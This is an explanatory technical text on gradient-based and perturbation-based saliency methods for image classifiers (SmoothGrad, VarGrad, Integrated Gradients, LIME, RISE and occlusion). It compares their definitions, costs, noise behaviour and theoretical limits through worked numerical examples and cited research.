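The three methods are linked by an identity that holds for any list of numbers: the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. If g_k is a pixel's derivative in copy k and ḡ is the mean over n copies,

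(1/n) Σ_k g_k² = ḡ² + (1/n) Σ_k (g_k − ḡ)².

The left side is SmoothGrad-squared, and the right side is VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. The identity is exact if the variance divides by n, as in Wang and colleagues' definition. The table applies the identity to three invented pixels and four noisy copies.

| Derivatives in the four copies | SmoothGrad | VarGrad | SmoothGrad-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
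| Pixel P: 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | **9** | **9** |
| Pixel Q: 2, 2, 2, 2 | **2** | 0 | 4 |
| Pixel R: 0, 2, 0, 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Pixel P strongly affects the score, but the direction of its effect keeps changing. SmoothGrad's averaging cancels the effect out, while SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad rank P first. Pixel Q has a steady effect, so VarGrad gives it zero. SmoothGrad-squared gives high values to both kinds of pixel. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad values are never negative, so they don't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

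VarGrad measures how the gradient varies around the image, not the marginal response. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) proves that, for a smooth class score and enough copies, VarGrad's result depends approximately on the higher derivatives alone, which describe this variation. For the linear score 3a + b, the gradient is the same everywhere, so VarGrad gives zero to both pixels even though both affect the score. SmoothGrad gives (3, 1) and SmoothGrad-squared gives (9, 1). Real networks are not linear, and in Hooker and colleagues' retraining tests VarGrad and SmoothGrad-squared both did far better than SmoothGrad.

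### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients measures contribution relative to a reference image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed it as a way to get past saturation using only ordinary gradients. The method follows a straight line from the reference image x′ to the real image x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average for each pixel by the pixel's total change:

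IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα.

Here S is the class score, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the image. If the reference is black, the images on the line are darker versions of the original.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both give x a score of zero. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the change in x, which is 2, gives 1, the same as f(2) − f(0).

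The same calculation works for the capped score, where 3a + b reaches the cap of 0.3 a quarter of the way along the line from black. The average gradient is therefore a quarter of (3, 1), or (0.75, 0.25). Multiplying it by the brightnesses, 0.1 and 0.9, gives 0.075 for a and 0.225 for b, the same scores as DeepLIFT. Integrated Gradients ranks b above a because b supplied more of the score. SmoothGrad gave the opposite ranking because it measures how strongly the score responds to changes in each pixel.

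The pixels' contributions add up to 0.3, the full difference in score between the image and the black reference. Integrated Gradients has this property, called completeness, for any reference. A small step along the line from the reference to the image changes the score by the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's derivative times its small change. Adding up these changes over all the steps gives both the total change in the score and the sum of the pixels' contributions, so the two are equal.

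In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x′_i) · (1/m) Σ_{k=1}^{m} ∂S(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂x_i.

For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), five steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96, while the exact answer is 1. With m = 1, the sum uses only the gradient at the image itself, so the answer is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference between S(x) and S(x′), and using more steps if they do not.

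The number of steps matters because much of the change in the score may happen in a short part of the line. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the score of Inception V4, a network trained on ImageNet, along the line from the reference. The score rises quickly near the reference and is almost flat after that, so a sum with few steps would include few points where the gradients are large. The article uses 500 steps.

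Passing the check means that the sum is accurate, but the network may not respond as the scores suggest when the pixels are removed. Completeness also has other limits, which are covered by attribution theory.

### How the reference image changes the map

Like gradient times input, Integrated Gradients gives black pixels a score of zero if the reference is black. A reference of any other single colour does the same to pixels of that colour, because the score is multiplied by x_i − x′_i, which is zero wherever the image matches the reference. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows this with a killer whale whose black parts do not appear in the map. For the dark-spot detector S = 5(1 − x), changing the reference from black to white raises a black pixel's score from 0 to (0 − 1) × (−5) = 5.

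This is hard to avoid with a single reference image. Ancona and colleagues explain that the reference has to use values that real pixels can also take, so the method cannot distinguish a pixel that is really black from one that is supposed to be missing.

The reference also affects what a positive or negative score means. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients with a black reference to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Pixels inside the lesions received negative scores and those around the edge positive ones, which they took to mean that the network focuses on the boundary. Strictly, a negative score means that brightening the pixel from black, along with the rest of the image, lowered the grade. A different reference might have produced a different pattern of scores.

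Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a reference with a class score near zero, so that the contributions account for the score of the image. The reference should also contain no signal. An adversarial image, such as a picture of a microscope altered very slightly to fool the network, might score zero for "elephant", but traces of it could appear in the map. They consider black and random noise both suitable, but suggest that black may show edges more cleanly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* discusses several alternatives.

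| Reference image | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| One colour, such as black | Pixels of that colour get zero |
| The valid image farthest from the original, with each value moved to the more distant end of its range | Contains a lot of information about the original |
| A blurred copy | Pixels similar to their neighbours may get low scores |
| Uniform random noise | Pixels that happen to match the noise get almost zero |
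| The original plus Gaussian noise | If the noise is weak, the object is still visible and there is little difference in the score to explain |

A newer proposal is to choose the reference by its position relative to the model's decision boundary, which separates one class from another. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) tests this on small synthetic datasets with two or three variables. With a poorly chosen reference, other segments of the boundary influenced the gradients along the line and distorted the scores. With the recommended reference, Integrated Gradients gave only positive scores. Photographs have far more variables, so these results are weak evidence for choosing a reference for images.

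### Averaging over several references

Averaging over many references makes the result depend less on any one of them. A direct approach would compute Integrated Gradients for each reference separately, which takes m gradients every time. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced a cheaper method called expected gradients. For each gradient it draws one reference x′ from the training data D and one random position α on the line to the image:

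EG_i = E_{x′~D, α~U(0,1)} [(x_i − x′_i) · ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i].

E stands for the average over these random draws. The scores add up to the score of the image minus the average score of the references, though only approximately when the number of draws is limited. Sarpong and Commey give the same formula for GradientSHAP.

Suppose the references for the dark-spot detector have brightnesses spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their average is 0.5, so a black pixel gets an average attribution of (0 − 0.5) × (−5) = 2.5. The black pixel no longer gets zero, but a mid-grey pixel now does on average. For a linear score, averaging over references gives the same result as using the average image as a single reference. With a deep network, the results can differ because the gradients vary along the line from each reference to the image.

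Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with Integrated Gradients on 18 measures, using synthetic, non-image data with correlated variables. Expected gradients did better on 17, but by small margins, such as 3.731 against 3.667. On images, *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

Expected gradients resembles SmoothGrad if the references are noisy copies of the image. Unlike SmoothGrad, it multiplies each gradient by the change between the noisy copy and the image, so it still measures contribution to a difference in the score.

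### Paths other than a straight line

Any smooth path between the same two images gives scores with the same total, but the path affects how that total is divided among the pixels. In the earlier example, the score is S = min(a, b), with a = 0.9, b = 0.4 and a black reference. If a brightens first, the score stays at 0 until b begins to brighten, so b gets the whole 0.4. If b brightens first, a gets it all. On the straight line, b is always the smaller value, so Integrated Gradients assigns the whole 0.4 to b.

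Averaging the two orders gives each pixel 0.2. This is its Shapley value, which comes from a game-theory method for dividing a payoff. Sundararajan and colleagues use a similar example and consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. The example also shows that GradientSHAP, despite its name, need not give exact Shapley values, because it follows straight lines.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest path and argue that it is the only path that always gives equal scores to pixels with identical roles and values. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer four new characterisations.

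Researchers mostly propose other paths to reduce visual noise. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) lists three possible causes of noise along the straight line: strong curvature of the network's output, a sum with too few steps, and the choice of reference. Its method adapts the path to the network and changes the least important pixels first. Sarpong and Commey note that the method preserves completeness but can give different scores to pixels with identical roles.

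Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, so it does not need a reference colour. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (2023) computes a reference for the image and can average over several references to suppress noise. XRAI sums Integrated Gradients scores over each segment of the image and divides by the segment's area. The resulting map is easier to read but does not rank the pixels within a segment.

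### Occlusion, RISE and LIME

Occlusion, RISE and LIME need only the network's output, so they work without access to its gradients. All three replace parts of the image with a fill and run the network on the result. Sarpong and Commey write the altered image as z ⊙ x + (1 − z) ⊙ x′, where the mask z is 1 for each pixel kept from the image x and 0 for each pixel taken from the reference x′.

Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the score falls. RISE covers many random parts of the image at once and gives each pixel the average score of the masked images in which it stayed visible. LIME divides the image into regions and hides random combinations of them. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the score based on which regions are visible, and uses the weights as the explanation.

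The two pixels allow four masks. The capped score is 0 if both pixels are black and 0.3 otherwise. The table shows each method's result. RISE and LIME weight every mask equally here, although LIME normally gives more weight to altered images that are closer to the original.

| Method | Pixel a | Pixel b |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 0.075 | 0.225 |
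| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 0 | 0 |
| RISE | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Occlusion misses both pixels because it removes only one at a time. RISE and LIME also hide the pixels together, so they detect that the pair matters. But if the image had a third pixel that the network ignored, RISE would give it 0.225, the average score over all masks, rather than zero, so only the differences between RISE scores are informative.

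Sundararajan and colleagues object that LIME may sample only images for which the score is flat, and so miss saturated pixels just as the gradient does. They also object that it takes a lot of computation for images, because the number of samples it needs grows with the number of pixels. Using regions instead of pixels reduces the computation, but every pixel in a region then gets the same score.

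Masked images may also be very unlike the images the network was trained on. Integrated Gradients can have the same problem, since the nearly black versions of a photograph it uses may be unlike the training images too.

Some recent methods use no gradients and search directly for the best set of regions. A greedy search starts from a reference image and repeatedly reveals the region that raises the score most. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best set of k regions need not be the first k that a greedy search reveals, because some regions are useful only in combination. The paper's method, TRACE, samples many sets of exactly k regions, keeps those with the highest scores, and then samples more sets like them. It suits a user who wants a set of regions and doesn't need a complete ranking.

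### Cost in passes

Counting forward and backward passes through the network gives a comparison of cost that does not depend on the hardware.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-squared or VarGrad, 50 copies | 50 | 50 |
| Integrated Gradients, 20 to 300 steps | 20 to 300, plus 1 to check completeness | 20 to 300 |
| SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients, 50 copies and 50 steps | 2,500 | 2,500 |
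| Expected gradients, 100 draws | 100 | 100 |
| Occlusion, 224-by-224 image in separate 16-by-16 patches | 197 | 0 |
| RISE or LIME | 1 per altered image | 0 |
| Greedy search over 64 regions | 2,080 | 0 |

The 100 draws for expected gradients come from Erion and colleagues' image maps, and the 64 regions come from Gu and colleagues' experiments. The greedy search tests 64 regions in its first round, 63 in its second, and so on, for a total of 2,080 tests.

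SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients always give each pixel its own score, and the number of passes they need does not depend directly on the number of pixels. Occlusion needs more passes as its patches shrink. Halving the patch width from 16 to 8 pixels quadruples the number of patches from 196 to 784.

The elapsed time also depends on how many passes can run at once. The noisy copies in SmoothGrad, the steps in Integrated Gradients and the masks in RISE are independent, so a graphics processor can handle them in batches. Guided Integrated Gradients must run its steps in order because it uses the gradients at each step to choose the next step.

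## Why gradients look noisy and what averaging removes

People usually average gradients because plain gradient maps look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that much of this noise comes from sharp local fluctuations in the gradient, which mean very little and which SmoothGrad averages out, but they said this needed further evidence. The other explanation they considered was that the maps are accurate, and that pixels scattered seemingly at random across the image really are central to the network's decision.

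SmoothGrad's evidence that gradients fluctuate sharply with small changes to an image comes from a single pixel. The paper adds faint random noise (σ = 0.01) to an image and follows the pixel's derivatives along the line from the original to the noisy copy. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives for red, green and blue changed a great deal, even relative to the largest value in the whole gradient. The example shows that such fluctuations occur, but not how much of the noise in a typical map they cause.

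The two explanations are compatible. Backpropagation computes the derivative exactly, so the fluctuations are a real property of the network. They become misleading when someone uses the derivative to predict the effect of a much larger change.

### A ripple in the score

Suppose the class score depends on the brightness x of one pixel as

f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x).

In the function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x), the first term rises steadily as the brightness x goes from black (0) to white (1). The second term is a ripple that never moves the score by more than 0.1. The derivative, f′(x) = 1 + 10 cos(100x), swings between −9 and 11. It goes from one extreme to the other when the brightness changes by about 0.03, or 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

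At x = 0 the derivative is 11, while the slope of the steady rise is 1. Brightening the pixel by 0.001 raises the score by 0.011, as the derivative predicts, whereas the steady slope predicts only 0.001. Brightening it by 0.5 raises the score by 0.47, which is close to the steady slope's prediction of 0.5 and far from the derivative's prediction of 5.5.

### SmoothGrad as the gradient of a blurred classifier

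With infinitely many noisy copies, SmoothGrad's average is the exact gradient of a different function, a blurred version of the classifier: S_σ(x) = E[S(x + ε)], where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The proof is short. For any fixed ε, the derivative of S(x + ε) with respect to x is the gradient of S at the shifted image. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

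∇S_σ(x) = E[∇S(x + ε)].

The corners of a ReLU network cause no difficulty because a noisy copy of the image almost never lands exactly on one. Zhou and colleagues write SmoothGrad's limit as a convolution, the operation behind most kinds of blurring.

S_σ averages the score over images close to x, so it blurs across images and does not mix neighbouring pixels of the map. For a linear classifier, the average score over the noise equals the score at x, so SmoothGrad leaves the gradient map unchanged, even if irregular weights make it look like static. SmoothGrad removes only the part of the gradient that varies between nearby images.

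In the ripple example, blurring multiplies the ripple by e^(−5000σ²) and leaves the steady rise alone.

| Noise σ | Share of the ripple left | Expected derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 100% | −9 to 11 |
| 0.01 | 61% | −5.1 to 7.1 |
| 0.02 | 14% | −0.4 to 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.0004% | 1 |

These values are for infinitely many copies. With σ = 0.05, the derivative of a single noisy copy has a standard deviation of about 7.1. The average of 50 copies therefore has a sampling error of 7.1/√50, or about 1, which is as large as the value being estimated. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take 5,000 copies.

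VarGrad, the variance of the derivatives, is about 50 in this example. Nearly all of that comes from the ripple, so VarGrad measures what SmoothGrad removes. Dividing VarGrad by the number of copies and taking the square root also gives an estimate of SmoothGrad's sampling error at each pixel.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) analyses ripples of all frequencies. A ripple of frequency k and height A adds up to kA to the derivative, so taking the gradient amplifies fast ripples. Averaging over noise multiplies this contribution by e^(−σ²k²/2), which suppresses the fast ripples again. SmoothGrad therefore responds most strongly to a band of frequencies around k = 1/σ. With σ = 0.05 the band is centred at k = 20, far below the example's ripple at k = 100, but with σ = 0.01 it is centred on that ripple.

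Changing σ can therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose the score is f(a) + 2b, and pixel a is at a point where the ripple is steepest. The plain gradient gives 11 to a and 2 to b, while SmoothGrad with σ = 0.05 gives 1 to a and 2 to b. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that changing σ can also reverse SmoothGrad-squared's rankings, and they show maps of one ResNet-50 network that differ considerably between settings.

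They also apply the frequency band to SmoothGrad-squared, but the ripple is a counterexample. Its squared swings do not cancel, so SmoothGrad-squared gives about 51 at both σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5. Averaging signed derivatives is the better choice for removing this kind of fluctuation.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a line from a reference image to the input, which reduces the fluctuations. For a pixel at 0.5 and a black reference, the average derivative is 0.95 and the contribution is 0.47. The ripple changes that contribution by only −0.03. A shorter line averages out less of the ripple. A pixel at 0.047 gets a contribution of −0.05 because the ripple outweighs the steady rise. This fits a proof by Mehrpanah and colleagues that the sign of the averaged gradient can depend on how far along the line the average extends.

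### Shattered gradients

Research on training neural networks gave an early account of why gradients fluctuate. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) plotted the gradients of untrained networks at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Each network took one number as input and had 200 ReLU units in each layer. The gradient of a network with one hidden layer resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

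"The Shattered Gradients Problem" proves that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers. Each input switches on half the units in a layer, and only half of those are also on for the other input. After L layers, the two inputs share only 1/2^L of their active paths, and the random weights on the other paths are unrelated. For 24 layers, the correlation is about one in 17 million.

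In residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, gradients shatter much more slowly. If the networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. With additional rescaling, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 for a network of 100 layers.

These results concern networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. The results also assume that two inputs share only a quarter of their active units, which is unlikely for two nearly identical copies of a photograph. Shattering is therefore a plausible cause of noisy maps, but it doesn't explain the noise in any particular trained classifier.

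### Expected frequency

More direct evidence comes from Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They treat the gradient map as a picture and split it into waves that run across it. Fine speckle consists of short waves, which have a high spatial frequency. If S(ω) is the share of the map's power at frequency ω, the expected frequency is

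EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω.

A smoother map has a lower expected frequency. The calculation uses values based on the ranks of the pixel scores instead of the scores themselves, so that a few extreme scores do not dominate the result.

This spatial frequency differs from the frequency of the ripple in f, which describes how the score changes as one pixel brightens. The paper's main theorem connects the two: for images whose neighbouring pixels are similar, the spectra of the network and its gradient map fall off at the same rate at high frequencies. A network with sharper transitions should therefore have noisier gradient maps.

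The proof replaces the trained network with a weighted sum of similarities between the image and the training images. For ReLU networks, the similarity function resembles e^(−|d|), where d is the difference between the two images. This function has a sharp corner at d = 0, where its derivative jumps. Across the picture, the brightness of the explained image sometimes crosses that of a training image. At each crossing, the difference passes through zero, so the gradient jumps and the map changes abruptly. The proof considers only one training image, assumes at least one crossing and treats the difference as linear near it. It makes the connection plausible, but the experiments are stronger evidence.

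The experiments replaced ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth version of it:

SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)).

The slope of softplus rises gradually instead of jumping like ReLU's. With β = 0.9, it goes from 0.1 at x = −2.4 to 0.9 at x = 2.4. Larger values of β bring softplus closer to ReLU. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained convolutional networks that differed only in β, with ten random starts for each of four settings: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet) at two image sizes. In all four, the expected frequency rose on average as β increased.

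This is good evidence that much of the noise reflects the function the network has learned, since changing that function changes the noise. However, the networks were simple, with three to five layers, and training stopped at a validation accuracy of 60 to 80 per cent to keep their accuracies similar. When the researchers removed this limit on Imagenette, the smoother networks were less accurate than the sharper ones, and the trend in frequency was less clear. Some of the sharp transitions may therefore help the network classify images.

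Network depth hardly affected the frequencies. Skip connections, which make a network residual, slightly increased the high-frequency part, and batch normalisation increased it more. These results are unexpected given shattered gradients, but the two studies measure different things. One compares gradients at different inputs, and the other compares neighbouring pixels within one map.

### The explanation gap

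Many explanation methods in effect show the gradient of a substitute function f̃ in place of the network f. For SmoothGrad, f̃ is the blurred classifier. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the two gradients, added up over the data:

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx.

The gap is zero for the plain gradient by definition. For most other methods the substitute function is unknown, so the researchers use the absolute change in expected frequency as a proxy. The table gives averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000, with the gap in brackets. The first two networks are small and trained on Imagenette, and the others are standard networks trained on ImageNet.

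| Method | Small network, ReLU | Small network, SoftPlus (β = 0.9) | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 (0) | 0.202 (0) | 0.263 (0) | 0.222 (0) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.202 (0) | 0.294 (0.031) | 0.222 (0) |
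| DeepLIFT | 0.394 (0.005) | 0.204 (0.002) | 0.254 (0.009) | 0.224 (0.003) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) | 0.133 (0.130) | 0.181 (0.041) |
| LRP | 0.394 (0.005) | undefined | 0.282 (0.019) | undefined |

(The paper prints 1.133 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, but 0.133 is the value that agrees with its gap.)

Grad-CAM has the largest gap on three of the four networks, as expected from its coarse grid. SmoothGrad's gap is large on the small ReLU network but modest on ResNet-50, so its effect on one network doesn't reliably predict its effect on another. Guided backpropagation has no gap on the SoftPlus network and the transformer, probably because they contain no ReLUs. Without ReLUs, the method blocks no signals and gives the plain gradient.

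The proxy is a weak measure of faithfulness because it compares only the amount of fine detail in two maps. Flipping a gradient map from left to right would leave its expected frequency unchanged, so the proxy gap would be zero even though the map would highlight the wrong pixels. Even the exact gap measures only how much a method has altered the marginal response given by the plain gradient, so it cannot identify the best method for measuring contribution or the effect of removal. In the earlier example with the capped score, the plain gradient gives zero to both pixels and still has a perfect gap of zero.

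### SmoothGrad and LIME

Although LIME uses no gradients, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad and a continuous form of LIME have the same expected result. Their version, C-LIME, adds Gaussian noise to the input, records the score of each noisy copy and fits an ordinary linear regression. If both methods use the same noise, the expected value for input i is

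cov(x_i + ε_i, S(x + ε)) / σ².

SmoothGrad's averaged gradient for each pixel equals the slope from a linear regression of the class score on the pixel values of the noisy copies. This follows from Stein's lemma, which relates the average derivative of a function of Gaussian noise to the function's covariance with that noise. You can therefore read SmoothGrad as the best linear summary of how the classifier behaves on the noisy copies. LIME also fits a linear model, but its usual image version hides whole regions instead of adding noise, so this result doesn't cover it.

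The two methods can need very different numbers of copies. For the ripple function with σ = 0.05, a regression on 50 copies has an error of about 0.2, compared with 1 for SmoothGrad, because the ripple is small in the score and large in the derivative. With many inputs, SmoothGrad needs fewer copies. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and an ordinary regression needs at least that many noisy copies to determine all the slopes. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the number SmoothGrad needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. They tested the theory on small networks with 2 to 15 inputs, using data that included company bankruptcies and online shopping, and the two explanations were already close with about 100 copies.

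The same paper shows that if the gradient's length never exceeds M, moving the image by a distance d changes the expected SmoothGrad map by at most a constant times Md/σ. For example, the derivative of S(x) = |x| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. After blurring, it passes through zero with a slope of about 0.8/σ. With σ = 0.2, moving x from −0.005 to 0.005 changes the SmoothGrad value by 0.04, while the plain gradient changes by 2. The bound applies to the average over infinitely many noisy copies, so a map computed from finitely many also has sampling error. More noise tightens the bound but makes the blurred classifier less like the real one.

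### Noise levels that adapt to the image

Adaptive schemes change which blurred classifier the map describes. Zhou and colleagues' AdaptGrad uses less noise for pixels close to black or white, so it blurs the score by a different amount for each pixel. Suppose two pixels both affect the score through the ripple function. The first is mid-grey, at 0.5, and gets a σ of about 0.22, so its expected value is 1. The second is nearly black, at 0.02, and gets a σ of about 0.009, which leaves two thirds of its ripple and an expected value of about −1.8. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.05 would give both pixels an expected value of about 1. AdaptGrad's scores for dark and mid-grey pixels are therefore not directly comparable.

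Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that AdaptGrad may keep more of the original gradient noise, and that its 95 per cent confidence level is still an empirical choice. Sparseness, which is higher when a map concentrates on fewer pixels, measures readability rather than faithfulness. On VGG16, AdaptGrad's maps scored 0.561 for sparseness, compared with 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.542 for the plain gradient.

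*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* proposes two other schemes, both for SmoothGrad-squared. The first chooses one σ for each image or data set by maximising the average squared gradient multiplied by σ^(5/2), so users aren't tempted to adjust σ until the map looks right. But the rule relies on the frequency band that fails for the ripple, where the product keeps growing with σ. The second scheme, SpectralLens, averages the maps over many noise levels. The result depends on the range of levels instead of a single σ, and computing it takes many more passes. Averaging also merges responses to small and large changes, which some users will want to keep separate.

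### When smoothing helps and when it hides what the model uses

Smoothing helps most when the user cares about image changes roughly as large as the noise it adds. For example, if a camera adds Gaussian noise of known strength, setting σ to that strength makes SmoothGrad the gradient of the model's average score over the camera's noisy images. The plain gradient could be dominated by rapid fluctuations in the score that the camera noise averages out.

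Smoothing can hide the most important information from someone looking for the smallest change that alters a decision. Suppose the score is the sum of the ripple function over 1,000 pixels, all black. Brightening each pixel by 0.016, about four brightness levels in an image file, raises the score by about 116. The plain gradient gives the right direction for every pixel. The smoothed gradient predicts a rise of only 16, because it leaves out the ripples that produce most of the effect. Smoothing would also hide this weakness from an engineer checking how fragile the network is, while VarGrad would reveal it.

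Another option is to make the network smoother. In the table above, the plain gradient of the SoftPlus network has a lower expected frequency than SmoothGrad on the ReLU network, with no explanation gap. This helps only someone who will deploy the smoother network and can accept a possible loss of accuracy. Training on noisy images is less certain to work. Smilkov and colleagues found that it made maps look cleaner and added to SmoothGrad's effect, but Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues found that it had a negligible effect on the high frequencies in their networks.

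Anyone who keeps an existing network can check its SmoothGrad map in two ways. The first is to compute the map twice with different random noise. If the top pixels change, the map needs more noisy copies of the image. The second is to compute it again with a different σ. If the top pixels then change more than they did between the first two maps, the network responds differently to small and large changes in the image, and any list of sensitive pixels should state the σ used.

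## What theory proves about choosing a method

The noise level σ determines which changes to the image a SmoothGrad map describes. Other methods involve a similar choice, although it may not be one of their settings. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that eight popular methods fit a simple function to the network over some set of altered images. The methods differ in which images they use and how they measure the fit.

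### Fitting a simple function to the network

Let f be the class score, x the image and g a weighted sum of the pixel values, g(x) = w · x. A method of this kind draws random alterations ξ from a neighbourhood Z. It uses a loss ℓ to measure how far g is from f on each altered image, and keeps the g with the lowest average loss:

g* = argmin_g E_{ξ~Z} [ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)].

The weights of g* form the attribution map. Han and colleagues compare the scores from f and g with a squared-error loss, and their derivatives with a gradient-matching loss.

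| Method | Altered images in the neighbourhood | What the fit compares |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The image plus Gaussian noise, as σ shrinks to zero | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | The image plus Gaussian noise with a chosen σ | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | Evenly dimmed copies, from black to the full image | Gradients with respect to the share of each pixel that remains |
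| LIME | Copies with random parts blacked out, weighted towards those closest to the image | Scores |
| Occlusion | Copies with one part blacked out | Drops in score |

The proof is simplest for SmoothGrad. The gradient of g is w everywhere, so gradient matching finds the w closest to the gradients of all the noisy copies. If a pixel's derivative is 2, 5 and 5 in three copies, the number with the smallest total squared distance from them is their mean, 4. SmoothGrad computes this mean, so the two results match exactly for any number of copies. Fitting g to the scores of the same copies instead gives the continuous form of LIME, which Agarwal and colleagues proved has the same expected result.

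For Integrated Gradients, the fit uses the derivative with respect to the fraction of a pixel's brightness that remains. By the chain rule, this equals the pixel's original brightness times the ordinary derivative with respect to that pixel. Averaging this product over the dimmed copies gives the usual Integrated Gradients formula.

Guided backpropagation, deconvolution, LRP and DeepLIFT do not fit this account, because their maps can depend on how a network computes its function. For example, two networks can compute the same capped score, min(3a + b, 0.3), one as 0.3 − ReLU(0.3 − 3a − b) and the other as 3a + b − ReLU(3a + b − 0.3). In the dark image with a = 0.02 and b = 0.1, the plain gradient is (3, 1) for both. Guided backpropagation gives (0, 0) for the first network, as shown earlier, but (3, 1) for the second, where the signal bypasses the ReLU.

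### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

A weighted sum cannot match a nonlinear network everywhere, and Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem builds on this. Each simple function has a largest loss over all possible images. Let d be the smallest value that this largest loss can take. The theorem proves that if an explanation fits the network well in one neighbourhood of an image, its largest loss is at least d in another neighbourhood of the same image.

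Suppose a classifier scores a single pixel by its distance from mid-grey, f(x) = |x − 0.5|, where the brightness x is between 0 and 1. The best straight-line approximation over the whole range is the constant 0.25, which is never wrong by more than 0.25. At x = 0.8 the gradient is 1, and the tangent line x − 0.5 fits perfectly from 0.5 to 1. But for a black pixel (x = 0), the tangent line predicts −0.5 when the true score is 0.5, an error of 1.

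The proof likewise finds the image on which the explanation does worst, and uses the straight line from the original image to that one as the new neighbourhood. The explanation's error there must be at least d, because every simple function has a worst error of at least d.

This result is modest. The worst image may be one that no camera would produce, so the theorem doesn't show that a method fails on the changes a particular user cares about. If the network is linear, d is zero and the theorem has no consequences. But it does rule out a method that is best for every purpose, as Yeh and colleagues' work on infidelity also suggested. A user has to choose the neighbourhood first, and the best explanation is then by definition the one that minimises the loss there.

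The way a test alters inputs can decide which method does best. Han and colleagues trained small networks on two tables of data, one on life expectancy by country and one on home loan applications. For 100 test cases at a time, they altered the inputs that each method ranked highest or lowest and recorded how far the prediction moved. When they replaced inputs with zero, LIME, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. These networks had 20 to 24 inputs, so the effect may be larger or smaller for images.

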